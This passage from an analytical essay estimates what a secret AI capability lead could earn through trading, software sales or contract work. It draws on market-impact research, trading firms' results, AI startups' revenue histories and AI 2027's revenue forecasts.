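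Whether an AI company would earn more by using its model privately or by selling access probably depends on the industry. Many businesses need local knowledge, licences and client relationships as well as a good model. An AI company would have to acquire these before it could compete with its own customers, so it may do better to sell them access. Trading on company announcements has fewer such requirements and quickly becomes less profitable when others have the same tool, so it is a stronger candidate for private use.

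Another objection is that a business may not last if it depends on an advantage that rivals will have within a year. This is a serious problem for software, because rivals with a similar model can make similar products and charge less. Some large customers might also take most of the lead period to agree to a contract. A software seller might keep some customers through habit or long contracts, but it would need to win them early. The objection matters less for trading, since a company keeps the profits it has already made when a competitor catches up.

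### What AI 2027 assumes about revenue and leads

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes another use for a secret lead, which is to speed up the company's own AI research. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025. In January 2027 it has a model, Agent-2, that can triple the pace of its research on algorithms. OpenBrain says it isn't releasing Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, but it mainly wants to concentrate on its own research. In March it develops Agent-3, which it also keeps in-house.

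In July, other US companies release models nearly as capable as those OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper. By then, OpenBrain has kept its best models from the public for about six months and used them for research instead of trading. Its secrecy is far from perfect, since Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February.

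OpenBrain's money comes from selling AI openly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects these figures for the leading company:

| Year | Revenue | Computing cost | Revenue minus computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 billion | $1.8 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2024 | $4 billion | $6 billion | −$2 billion |
| 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion | −$2 billion |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | $5 billion |
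| 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion |

Wages and other costs would reduce the figures in the final column. In the main scenario, 2026 revenue is only $35 billion, which would not cover that year's computing costs.

In the forecast, the company cuts the share of its chips serving customers from 28% in 2026 to 13% in the last quarter of 2027, and raises the share running research experiments from 6% to 35%. Because its total supply grows almost fourfold, it still has about 75% more chips serving customers, but it has about 22 times as many running experiments.

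The revenue figures draw on work by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped write parts of the scenario. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) examined how OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annualised revenue by mid-2027. About two-thirds of that revenue would have to come from AI agents that do the work of assistants, customer service staff, programmers and other employees. Revenue from agents would need to grow from $0.5 billion to about $63 billion in roughly two years.

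This showed how a chosen target could be reached and was not FutureSearch's prediction. In a separate May 2025 forecast, FutureSearch (2025) expected OpenAI to reach only $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% range of $11 billion to $70 billion. *Comments on “AI 2027”* called the scenario's $140 billion for 2027 implausible, partly because it was higher than OpenAI's own forecast for 2029.

Sales have since grown much faster than the cautious forecasts predicted. OpenAI was approaching $50 billion in annualised revenue at the end of September 2026 and projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to FutureSearch. The scenario's leading company was supposed to reach $55 billion in 2026, and Anthropic had passed that by the end of July. The $140 billion figure for 2027 no longer looks far-fetched.

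*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, puts the gap between the top US companies at zero to two months, instead of the three to nine the scenario assumed. The revenue prediction was more accurate, as OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

A company evidently doesn't need a long lead to grow its revenue quickly, and fast growth makes secrecy more expensive. A company with sales of $140 billion a year takes in nearly $12 billion a month. A private venture that made $1 billion a month would bring in less than a tenth of that, and any customers the company lost by holding back its best model would reduce the gain.

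## Trading firms' records: how much markets pay and how fast

Because of market impact, a trader who puts twice as much money behind a good forecast usually earns less than twice as much. In the earlier example of the $50 share, every million shares bought raised the price by the same amount. In real markets, the first million shares raise the price more than the next million do. Researchers have measured this pattern well enough to estimate how large a trade should be and what it can earn.

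The same effect limits whole strategies. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) defines a portfolio's capacity as the amount of investment at which total profit peaks. Profit peaks because market impact raises the percentage cost of trading as the investment grows. If that percentage were fixed, a strategy that made 1% on $1 million would also make 1% on $1 trillion. Strategies that trade less often have more capacity, but someone with a lead of only a few weeks can't wait long for a forecast to pay off.

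### The square-root law

Large traders rarely buy everything at once. They split a big order, which researchers call a metaorder, into many small ones and place them over minutes, hours or days. The square-root law gives the average price movement from the first small order to the last:

*I* = *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*)

- *I* is the price movement, as a fraction of the price.
- *Q* is the total size of the metaorder.
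- *V* is the total amount of trading in that asset in a day.
- *σ* is the daily volatility, or the typical size of a day's price change.
- *Y* is a constant, usually not far from 1.

If *σ* is 2% and *Y* is 1, an order equal to 1% of a day's trading moves the price by 0.2% on average. An order four times as large moves it only twice as much, by 0.4%.

Trading more slowly doesn't seem to reduce how much an order moves the price. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of market trading while it lasts and the other 1%. Both move the price by about the same amount, even though the first takes ten times as long.

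### How well the law holds

The most thorough test covers the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every order from 2012 to 2019, with codes that let them follow individual traders. They treated an unbroken run of buy orders or sell orders from one trader as a metaorder and compared its size with the accompanying price movement. The exponent relating the two would be 0.5 if price movement grew with the square root of size and 1 if it grew in proportion to size. Across 2,299 sets of stock data, the exponent averaged 0.489, and the spread around that average was about what chance would produce. *Y* averaged 0.84.

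The law also held for 1,293 active traders examined separately, with an average exponent of 0.493. These traders presumably used many different strategies, so an AI trader would probably face much the same curve.

Evidence from other markets is less complete but consistent. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) found a best-fitting exponent of 0.50 for Apple shares, with an uncertainty range of 0.32 to 0.66. The public records don't show who placed each order, so Vasaikar inferred which ones belonged together. This makes *Y* uncertain. The estimate was 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for different traders' orders being combined by mistake. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) assigns public trades to imaginary traders and finds the same curve for Paris shares and for futures on the Eurostoxx share index. For the futures, the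 curve holds across order sizes that differ by a factor of about 10,000.

Researchers still disagree about the law's cause. Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives it from the premise that price changes must stay hard to predict, because other traders quickly exploit any pattern. Bouchaud and colleagues doubt this, since other traders would have to work out which anonymous orders came from the same trader. They think the law has more to do with how much buying and selling must balance. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, likewise attributes impact to the mechanics of trading. If so, a large order moves the price even if nobody suspects that the buyer knows something, and anonymity alone wouldn't protect the user of a secret model.

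### The best size for a trade

Suppose a trader expects a price to rise by a fraction *α* more than the market expects. This is the trader's edge. As the trader buys, the price climbs along the square-root curve, and half of the final movement has happened by the time the order is a quarter complete. The average of √*x* between 0 and 1 is two-thirds, so the average purchase costs two-thirds of the final movement more than the starting price. The profit is

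*P* = *Q* × (*α* − ⅔*Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*)).

A bigger order applies the edge to more money but raises the average cost. Differentiating with respect to *Q* gives the profit on the next dollar:

d*P*/d*Q* = *α* − *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*).

Profit peaks where this equals zero, which gives the best order size, *Q\**, and the profit at that size, *P\**:

*Q\** = *V*(*α*/*Yσ*)² and *P\** = *αQ\**/3.

At that point the trader's own buying has pushed the price up by the full *α*, so another dollar would earn nothing. On average, impact uses up two-thirds of the edge, and the trader keeps a third. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) gives the same two-thirds figure for a long-lasting forecast in a fuller model, where impact fades after each trade.

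Take an asset with $1 billion of trading a day and daily volatility of 2%, and let *Y* be 1. With an edge of 1%, these are the results for different order sizes:

| Order size | Share of the day's trading | Average impact cost | Profit | Return on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 0.13% | $87,000 | 0.87% |
| $50 million | 5% | 0.30% | $351,000 | 0.70% |
| $100 million | 10% | 0.42% | $578,000 | 0.58% |
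| $250 million | 25% | 0.67% | $833,000 | 0.33% |
| $500 million | 50% | 0.94% | $286,000 | 0.06% |

The most profitable trade is $250 million, which earns about $0.83 million. That is 25 times the size of a $10 million trade but earns less than ten times as much. Above $250 million, profit falls, and an order of more than about $560 million loses money even though the forecast is correct.

### How much a better forecast is worth

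In this model, the best order size grows with the square of the edge, and profit grows with the cube of the edge. If the edge doubles from 1% to 2%, the best order is $1 billion and the profit is $6.7 million, eight times the profit at 1%. A forecaster much better than any before could therefore earn far more than past trading records suggest.

Profit grows with the cube of the edge, so weak forecasts earn very little. With an edge of 0.1%, the best order is $2.5 million and the profit is about $830, a thousandth of the profit with a 1% edge. An edge of 1% is very large for an asset that typically moves 2% in a day. Many real opportunities are likely to be much smaller, and ordinary fees could wipe out the profit.

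A small improvement would be worth most to a firm that already trades well. If all its edges became 10% larger, its profit in the model would rise by about a third. An AI developer starting from nothing would first need to match existing firms' forecasts.

### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is the cost of selling. The trader has to sell the shares to collect the profit, and selling pushes the price down. If the impact of buying has faded by then and selling costs as much as buying did, the best order in the example falls from $250 million to $62.5 million, and the profit falls to about $0.21 million, a quarter of the original figure. Selling would cost less if many others wanted to buy after the forecast came true.

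The $250 million order is also larger than the evidence covers. Bouchaud and colleagues say that researchers typically observe the law for orders of up to about a tenth of a day's trading. Within that limit, a trader with a 1% edge would earn $0.58 million before the cost of selling. Doubling the edge would raise this to $1.58 million, or 2.7 times as much, not eight times. A trader with a better forecast might therefore have to find more trades to earn most of the extra profit.

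The law also describes an average, and the profit calculations assume that the trader knows the true edge. In practice, forecasts fail and individual trades can lose far more than 1%. Buying several similar shares at once may push up all their prices, so trades that look separate can make each other more expensive. A trader whose forecast others will soon discover has to trade faster, which costs more.

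Underestimating impact costs a trader more than overestimating it. If *Y* is really 1 but the trader thinks it is 0.5, the trader will buy $1 billion instead of $250 million and lose $3.3 million, even with a correct forecast. A trader who thinks *Y* is 2 will buy too little but still earn about $0.42 million, half of the best possible profit. Hey and colleagues found the same kind of asymmetry when traders misjudge the shape of the impact curve or how quickly impact fades.

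The curve is estimated from about 190,000 futures metaorders that the investment firm Capital Fund Management placed between 2012 and 2022. A new entrant would have no such history. It could use public records, but Vasaikar's two estimates of *Y* for Apple differ by a factor of two, which is enough to turn a profit into a loss in the example above.

In the model, earning $1 billion a month after the cost of selling would take 4,800 trades like the one in the example, or nearly 230 every trading day. If each position lasted one day, the trader would need about $14 billion of capital. Few shares have $1 billion of trading a day, so the trader would also need to use other markets, such as currencies, bonds and futures.

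### Medallion's record and its limit

Medallion, the in-house fund of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, has the best-known long record. It compounded at 63.3% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to the finance professor Bradford Cornell. At that rate, $1 invested at the start would have grown to about $4 million.

No one could have invested billions on those terms for three decades. Renaissance kept the fund near $10 billion in its later years and paid out profits instead of reinvesting them all. If $10 billion had kept growing at 63.3% a year, it would have passed $1.3 trillion in ten years, and the fund's own trades would have moved prices too much to sustain that return.

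A $10 billion fund earning 63.3% a year makes about $6.3 billion in a year. Over seven weeks, the same rate gives 6.8%, or about $680 million. Insiders with $10 million would make about $680,000 in those seven weeks. These figures are rough because the 63.3% is a long-run return that includes years when the fund was much smaller and its trades moved prices less.

Medallion's ceiling was specific to its forecasts and the markets it traded in. Under the model above, doubling every edge would have raised its capacity to about $40 billion and its yearly profit to about $50 billion. This might not have been possible in real markets, especially if the larger orders went beyond the range in which researchers have tested the law. But $10 billion isn't necessarily the limit for other traders, and Jane Street has since earned far more than one would expect from Medallion's size.

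### Jane Street

Jane Street is a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell assets throughout the day and profits from small price differences. It also takes positions that last from minutes to months. In 2025 it made a record $39.6 billion in net trading revenue, according to Anirban Sen of Reuters (2026). This is its gains after direct trading costs but before pay, other expenses and tax.

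Jane Street's revenue had nearly quadrupled in two years. The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024) reports revenue of $10.6 billion for 2023, about the same as the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, the firm made $16.1 billion in revenue and $10.3 billion in profit (Sen, 2026).

Jane Street then lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. It had still made more than $40 billion for the year by mid-August (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). If the whole loss counts against net trading revenue, the firm made about $55 billion in the other six and a half months, or more than $8 billion a month.

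Sen (2026), in *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, links the whole loss to Jane Street's exposure to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies. Doherty and colleagues, however, say that the fund and bad bets on Asian shares caused only part of the loss. In either case, much of the loss came from holding risky assets, which is different from earning small amounts on thousands of quick trades.

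### Trading revenue and gains on private companies

Jane Street's revenue also includes gains on its stakes in private companies, which are weak evidence of how much a better trading model could earn. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that private investments added about $830 million to revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or about 12%, mostly from Anthropic.

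Those figures imply total revenue of about $6.9 billion for the quarter, or about $6.1 billion without the private investments. At the lower rate, Jane Street would make roughly $3.3 billion in seven weeks, before pay and other expenses. This is a better benchmark for trading than the record yearly total, though it may still include gains on long-held shares in public companies.

Applying the same 12% to all of 2025 would leave about $35 billion from trading. But this could be too high, because rising valuations of private companies may have contributed much more in the fourth quarter than in the third. Revenue jumped to $15.5 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026).

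The size of Jane Street's original investment in Anthropic is unclear. According to court documents described in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, Jane Street was buying nearly $100 million of shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in March 2024. But Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, puts the purchase at $1.34 billion. A rise in the value of such a stake increases the firm's reported revenue before it sells any shares, so the gain may not provide cash to spend.

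### What it took to earn that much

Jane Street, which started in 2000, has about 3,500 employees and brought in more than $11 million in revenue per employee in 2025. Sen attributes its recent gains in market share to pricing tools it developed over 25 years. The firm can also trade directly on more than 200 exchanges and other venues. A capable model could write trading software much faster than people can, but it would still need data, accounts and permission to trade.

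Most of Jane Street's trading capital belongs to its owners, who had $21.3 billion in the business at the time of its 2024 debt deal, according to The Star. Its 2023 revenue was about half that sum. Having its own capital allows the firm to hold positions through bad periods instead of selling when outside investors want their money back.

A leading AI company could match this capital. Anthropic has roughly $131 billion on hand, about six times what Jane Street's owners had in the firm then, but it lacks the rest of the trading business. Insiders acting alone would lack the capital too, so Jane Street's profits are a very poor guide to what they could earn.

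Some of Jane Street's strategies look well suited to an AI model. Its fastest trades take a fraction of a second, probably too little time for a large language model to analyze each one. But Sen reports that medium-frequency strategies, which hold positions for several minutes to several days, helped produce the record first quarter of 2026. A model that was slower but better at interpreting news or company accounts could compete there, provided its forecasts were good enough.

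### Other trading firms and hedge funds

Jane Street's rivals have also made very large sums. Citadel Securities is an electronic market maker founded by Ken Griffin. Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* gives its results for the second quarter of 2026, and Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* (2026) gives those of another competitor:

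| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 | Revenue in one quarter of 2026 | Net profit in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | $16.1 billion (first quarter) | $10.3 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion (second quarter) | $7.4 billion |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $7.3 billion (second quarter) | $3.3 billion |

Hudson River made nearly as much in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025, and Citadel Securities more than tripled its revenue from a year earlier. Both benefited from sharp market movements, which Hedgeweek links to the war in Iran and swings in technology shares. A secret model could therefore earn much less during a seven-week lead if markets were calm than if they were volatile.

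Costs matter too. Net profit was around 65% of revenue at Jane Street and Hudson River but only 45% at Citadel Securities.

Hedge funds are a larger group. They invest for clients, often with borrowed money, and can bet on prices falling as well as rising. LCH Investments, a firm that invests in hedge funds, estimated that the industry gained about $289 billion after fees in 2024, or about $24 billion a month. One percent of that would be $240 million a month.

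A new trader could in principle earn more than the industry total, since market makers and banks also make trading profits. But a better forecaster couldn't simply take over the whole total, because part of it comes from owning assets when markets rise and from accepting the risk that they fall. Medallion and Jane Street are famous because they did so well, so their returns are weak evidence of a newcomer's chance of success.

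### What leverage added at Situational Awareness

Insiders with little money might try to borrow more. Leverage is the ratio of a trader's total investments to the trader's own money. With leverage *L*, investment return *r* and borrowing cost *i*, the return on the trader's own money is

*L* × *r* − (*L* − 1) × *i*.

At four times leverage, a trader puts up $100, borrows $300 and invests the $400. Ignoring interest, a 10% rise in the investments makes $40, a 10% fall loses $40, and a 25% fall loses the trader's entire $100.

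Leverage also rises as prices fall. After a 10% fall, the investments are worth $360 and the trader has $60 left, so leverage is six. To get back to four, the trader must sell $120 of investments, a third of what remains. Lenders can force such a sale through a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. If the position is large, selling pushes prices down further and can lead to more margin calls.

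Situational Awareness experienced something like this in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched the fund in 2024. It started with about $225 million and had well over $20 billion in assets about two years later, according to *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026). Its cumulative gains exceeded 1,000%. A 1,000% gain would have turned the initial money into only about $2.5 billion, so much of the growth probably came from new investors, gains on their money and borrowing.

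The fund rose 439% after fees in the first half of 2026, reportedly using up to fourfold leverage, according to SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026). At that average pace, a seven-week investment would have gained about 57%, compared with less than 7% at Medallion's long-run rate. But the fund then lost 67% in July (Sen and Saini, 2026). It was still up about 80% for the year, but someone who invested at the end of June would have lost two-thirds of their money.

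Duprey says that three companies, CoreWeave, SanDisk and IREN, made up three-quarters of the portfolio. Other AI-related shares, such as Nebius and SK hynix, fell 27% to 51% in a month even though the companies reported rapid growth. With constant four times leverage, falls that large across the whole portfolio would have wiped out the fund. Its loss was smaller, which suggests that leverage was lower for at least part of the month or that other positions offset some of the losses.

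The fund sold most of its public shares to Citadel, the hedge fund firm that Griffin runs separately from Citadel Securities. In a letter quoted by Sen and Saini, Aschenbrenner wrote that prices had moved rapidly against the fund while market liquidity dried up. Selling in these conditions is expensive because, under the square-root law, an order of the same size moves the price 2.8 times as far if volatility doubles and daily trading halves.

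Other traders also knew some of what the fund owned. Aschenbrenner described unfavourable trading in shares publicly associated with the fund and compared the situation to a bank run. A hidden trader might avoid some of this pressure, though its lenders would still know its positions. The fund's troubles also attracted regulators. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had subpoenaed Wall Street banks for information about the fund's trading, but noted that such inquiries may end without action.

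Situational Awareness's record shows how quickly a leveraged investor can gain or lose money without a lasting advantage in short-term trading. But the fund made its money from a general bet on AI companies, so we can't infer from its record what a secret model could earn from many separate forecasts. The fund also used AI heavily, and Duprey puts its recent spending on Claude at $18 million a year. It doesn't publish what it would have earned without Claude, so its results can't replace controlled trials of AI traders.

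Leverage is most useful to someone who has far less money than the market can absorb. In the earlier example, insiders who invested their own $10 million would make $87,000 on one trade, before the cost of selling. If they borrowed another $30 million, they would make about $293,000 before interest and the cost of selling, but they would risk losing their whole stake before the lead was over. A company with $10 billion would gain nothing from borrowing for that trade, because it should invest at most $250 million. It would need more good forecasts to increase its profits.

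## Sales records of software companies and contract-work firms

A trader with money and a good forecast can start buying within seconds, but a seller has to find customers first. The Swedish AI company Lovable passed $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after launch, sooner than any software company before it, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding platform Lovable becomes fastest-growing software startup ever* (2025). Customers had probably paid it only a little over $20 million in total by then.

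### Lovable and Cursor

Lovable lets people build websites and apps by describing what they want in plain language. It launched in November 2024 as a new version of GPT Engineer, an open-source tool that was already popular with programmers. Most of the company's revenue history here comes from *Lovable*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The profile's figures are partly from announcements and partly estimates. The February 2025 figure comes from Sacra's *Lovable at $17M ARR*, and the June 2025 figure comes from Asplund's *Lovable at $84M ARR growing 36% MoM*.

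| Date | Annualised revenue | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 | $7 million | – |
| End of February 2025 | $17 million | 1.6 months |
| End of June 2025 | $84 million | 1.7 months |
| Late November 2025 | $200 million | 3.8 months |
| March 2026 | $400 million | about 4 months |
| September 2026 | $600 million | about 11 months |

Lovable grew fastest when it was small. In February 2025 it had 30,000 paying customers, who spent an average of about $47 a month. Growth had slowed greatly by November 2026, when its head of growth, Verna (2026), still put annualised revenue at just over $600 million in *How did Lovable grow so fast?*.

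Founded repeats a report that Lovable added $100 million in revenue in one month in early 2026. That figure was annualised, so monthly sales rose by only about $8 million.

Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, had a much slower start. It launched in March 2023, according to Bao (鲍) in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese-language history of the company. Its annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million in about 12 months, by the end of 2024, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. Revenue therefore doubled every 1.8 months over that period, but it was still about $1 million some nine months after launch.

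Cursor kept growing quickly for longer than Lovable did. It went from $200 million in April 2025 to $2 billion in February 2026, doubling about every three months. After that the reports conflict. The Decoder gives $3 billion for the end of April 2026, while Barchart gives about $2.6 billion for June.

### What customers had paid after two, four, seven and twelve months

None of these companies publishes its cash receipts month by month, but we can estimate sales by assuming steady growth between the dated figures. The estimates below add a third product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which became generally available in May 2025. Anthropic announced in September that Claude Code had passed $500 million in annualised revenue, with usage up more than tenfold in three months, and later that it had reached $1 billion in November. Bao gives $2.5 billion for February 2026. The estimate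 assumes a starting level of $50 million, a tenth of the September figure.

| Product and starting point | Sales after 2 months | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, from $1 million in annualised revenue | $0.3 million | $0.8 million | $3 million | $21 million |
| Lovable, from launch | $1 million | $3 million | $14 million | $69 million |
| Claude Code, from general release | $20 million | $85 million | $310 million | at least $1.2 billion |

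The last entry assumes that Claude Code's sales stayed at their February level for the rest of its first year, so the true figure is probably higher. The Cursor row makes the company's growth look faster than it was, because it leaves out the months Cursor took to reach $1 million.

Claude Code sold about 22 times as much as Lovable in its first seven months. Both products write software, and Lovable relies partly on Anthropic's models. But Anthropic already had a well-known brand and many business customers, and Claude Code had been available as a preview since February. The earlier example, in which a product reaches $168 million in sales by month seven, is therefore plausible for a leading AI company and very optimistic for a few insiders starting a business under a new name.

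Both would probably earn little in the shortest window. Lovable sold about $600,000 in its first seven weeks and Claude Code about $12 million, and those figures don't count the time spent building the products. These are among the most successful products of the past few years, so a typical new product would earn far less.

Selling software doesn't take many people. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable* that the company had 146 staff and $500 million in annualised revenue, or about $3.4 million per employee. Bao puts Cursor's staff at 700. A small group could in principle run a business of this kind, especially if an AI did the programming and customer support.

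### Anthropic as the upper reference

Anthropic's total sales are the best available upper limit on what a secret AI lead could earn. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about a twelvefold increase, or a doubling every 3.3 months. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would sell about $9.2 billion in seven weeks.

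Growth has been uneven. Sales rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, a doubling every 2.3 months. They then rose 47% in the third quarter, a doubling every 5.4 months. A forecast made in June that assumed second-quarter growth would continue would have been far too high.

Anthropic is an imperfect guide to what a secret lead could earn, mainly because it started from a large base. If a new business started at $7 million in annualised revenue, Lovable's level about six weeks after launch, and matched Anthropic's doubling time of 3.3 months, after a year its annualised revenue would be $85 million and its total sales about $31 million. Anthropic sold $33.2 billion in nine months of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

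The other problem is that Anthropic sells the model itself. Its customers bring their own data and find their own uses for the model, so Anthropic doesn't have to understand each industry it sells to. The holder of a secret lead can't sell its model without revealing it. It can sell only what the model produces, so it has to decide what to make and for whom.

### What a secret holder could sell

Customers of live services such as Lovable, Cursor and Claude Code give the AI a task and see how well it does. If one of these services ran on a secret model clearly better than the public ones, any rival could discover this by buying a subscription. The company could sell a limited service to a few customers or deliberately make the model worse, but either would reduce sales.

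A safer choice is finished software, such as an accounting program that the secret model wrote but that runs without it. Such software can earn money even faster than the AI companies have. The Japanese studio Pocketpair released the game *Palworld* in January 2024 and announced a month later that it had sold 15 million copies on the online store Steam. At the US price of about $30, that would be $450 million. The real total was lower because of a launch discount, lower prices in some countries and the store's cut, but probably still in the hundreds of millions.

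Pocketpair took about three years to make *Palworld*, and very few games sell as well. An AI could make such a game much faster. It could also make hundreds of games and hope that one succeeded, although they would compete for players' time. It couldn't easily ensure a hit, though, so *Palworld* is evidence of what is possible in a month but a bad basis for estimating the average.

Verna's explanation of Lovable's growth also suggests that good software isn't enough. She says the market creates the opportunity for extraordinary growth, and the company has to be in a position to use it. Lovable arrived just as AI models became good enough to build apps for people who can't program. A secret model could write software much faster, but software is no longer scarce. Lovable's customers alone start 1.2 million new projects every week.

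### How much of the revenue is left

The cost of running the AI takes a large share of sales. Lovable's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 36% in May 2025, according to Sacra. At that margin, its $69 million of first-year sales would leave about $25 million for staff, marketing and other expenses. Lovable was aiming for a 65% margin in the second half of 2026. Bao reports that Cursor's gross margin was negative for a time, meaning that serving customers cost it more than they paid.

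Both companies buy much of their AI from OpenAI and Anthropic, which charge more than the models cost to run. A developer using its own secret model would pay only the running cost, though it would lose whatever the chips could have earned elsewhere. Finished software would cost even less to provide, because most of the computing happens once, during development.

Marketing can be a major expense alongside computing. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, doubling every 6.6 months, according to financial statements reported by Fortune (2026). Running the service cost $7.5 billion, sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion, and administration cost $1.57 billion. Together, these costs exceeded revenue by $1.7 billion, not counting the $19.18 billion spent on research and development. A seller with these figures would therefore have lost money even if it treated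 research as money already spent. OpenAI's costs are a pessimistic guide, though, because it serves a huge number of free users.

Anthropic does better, though it reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, which have nothing to do with serving customers. Without those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, according to Nolan. That margin was down from 19% in the second quarter, mainly because the company had to rent computing power at short notice, which costs significantly more than its long-term deals.

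Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, which is almost 60% of revenue. A private venture that needed many more chips for just a few months would also have to pay the short-term price for them or take them from the developer's other work.

### Competing with one's own customers

An AI company that sold software privately would sometimes compete with firms that buy its models, as Anthropic did with Cursor. In its early days, Cursor accounted for about 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited by Bao. Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its executives privately told Cursor's management that the tool was more of a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was about $500 million higher than Cursor's.

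Anthropic evidently gained much more from Claude Code than it lost in business from Cursor. But Cursor responded by developing its own models, starting from an open-weight Chinese one, and SpaceX then agreed to buy Cursor. A developer that used a secret model to undercut its customers could push them towards rivals in the same way, and it might lose their business for much longer than the lead lasted. Insiders working for themselves would have no such customers to lose.

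### Selling a share of the business

Fast-growing companies often get money from investors sooner than from customers. Lovable had raised more than $225 million by November 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Lovable's CEO targets enterprise customers*), more than three times its estimated sales up to then. By September 2026 it had raised about $950 million and made perhaps $430 million in sales.

Selling the whole company can bring in even more. SpaceX's offer for Cursor in June 2026 was worth $60 billion, or about 23 times annualised revenue by Barchart's figure. If the holder of a secret lead could build a business with $100 million in annualised revenue and sell it at even a quarter of that multiple, they would receive nearly $600 million. But SpaceX offered shares instead of cash, and buyers usually spend weeks or months examining a young company.

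The share price also depends on the buyer expecting growth to continue. A business built on a temporary lead might be worth little once rivals caught up, and a seller who hid that dependence could face fraud claims. Investors who knew about the secret model would pay for it, but telling them would make the secret harder to keep. Selling shares can therefore add to sales revenue, but not reliably.

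### The size of contract markets

One advantage of contract work over software is that the customers already exist and have budgets. The freelance platform Upwork reported that clients spent about $4 billion through it in 2024. Grand View Research estimated that business-process outsourcing, in which firms take over tasks such as customer service and payroll, was worth about $300 billion that year. The US Government Accountability Office counted $755 billion in federal contracts, and the research firm Gartner estimated worldwide spending on IT services at about $1.6 trillion.

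| Market in 2024 | Yearly spending | One percent of it, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork | $4 billion | $3.3 million |
| Business-process outsourcing | $300 billion | $250 million |
| US federal contracts | $755 billion | $630 million |
| IT services | $1.6 trillion | $1.3 billion |

The last three overlap, since governments buy IT services and many firms sell both kinds of outsourcing. Much of the federal total goes to weapons, construction and other things that a language model can't deliver. Still, the IT services market is so large that a new supplier wouldn't quickly reach its limits. The supplier's capacity depends more on how many clients would hand over their work, how many chips are free, and how much of the work an AI can do. Controlled tests can measure the last of these better than sales records can.

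Accenture, one of the largest IT services firms, had revenue of $69.7 billion in the year to August 2025 and about 779,000 employees, or roughly $89,000 per employee. An AI that did the work of 10,000 of them at the same prices would bill about $75 million a month, and it would have to do the work of about 134,000 to bill $1 billion a month. Accenture built its client relationships over decades, and no new firm has come close to that size within a year.

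### How fast contract-labour firms have grown

The fastest growth has come from firms that supply human experts to AI developers. Mercor, a US company, recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and others to write and grade training material for AI models. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in 2025 that annualised revenue had grown from $1 million to $500 million in 17 months. At that rate, revenue doubled every 1.9 months on average, about as fast as Cursor's did in its best year. If the doubling was steady, clients would have paid about $114 million in total over the 17 months.

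Mercor doesn't keep most of that money, because its revenue figure includes contractors' pay, which came to more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025. If Mercor kept 30% of what clients paid, it would have had about $34 million from those 17 months to cover its own costs. Upwork reports its clients' spending separately from its own revenue. In 2024, its clients spent $4 billion, and its revenue was $769 million, or about 19% of that.

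An AI contractor would keep more of its billings because it has no human workers to pay, only computing costs and any platform fees. If computing were cheap, a firm that grew as Mercor did could earn close to $100 million in 17 months. But most of that would come near the end. With the same doubling time, the firm would have billed only about $3 million after seven months and $18 million after twelve.

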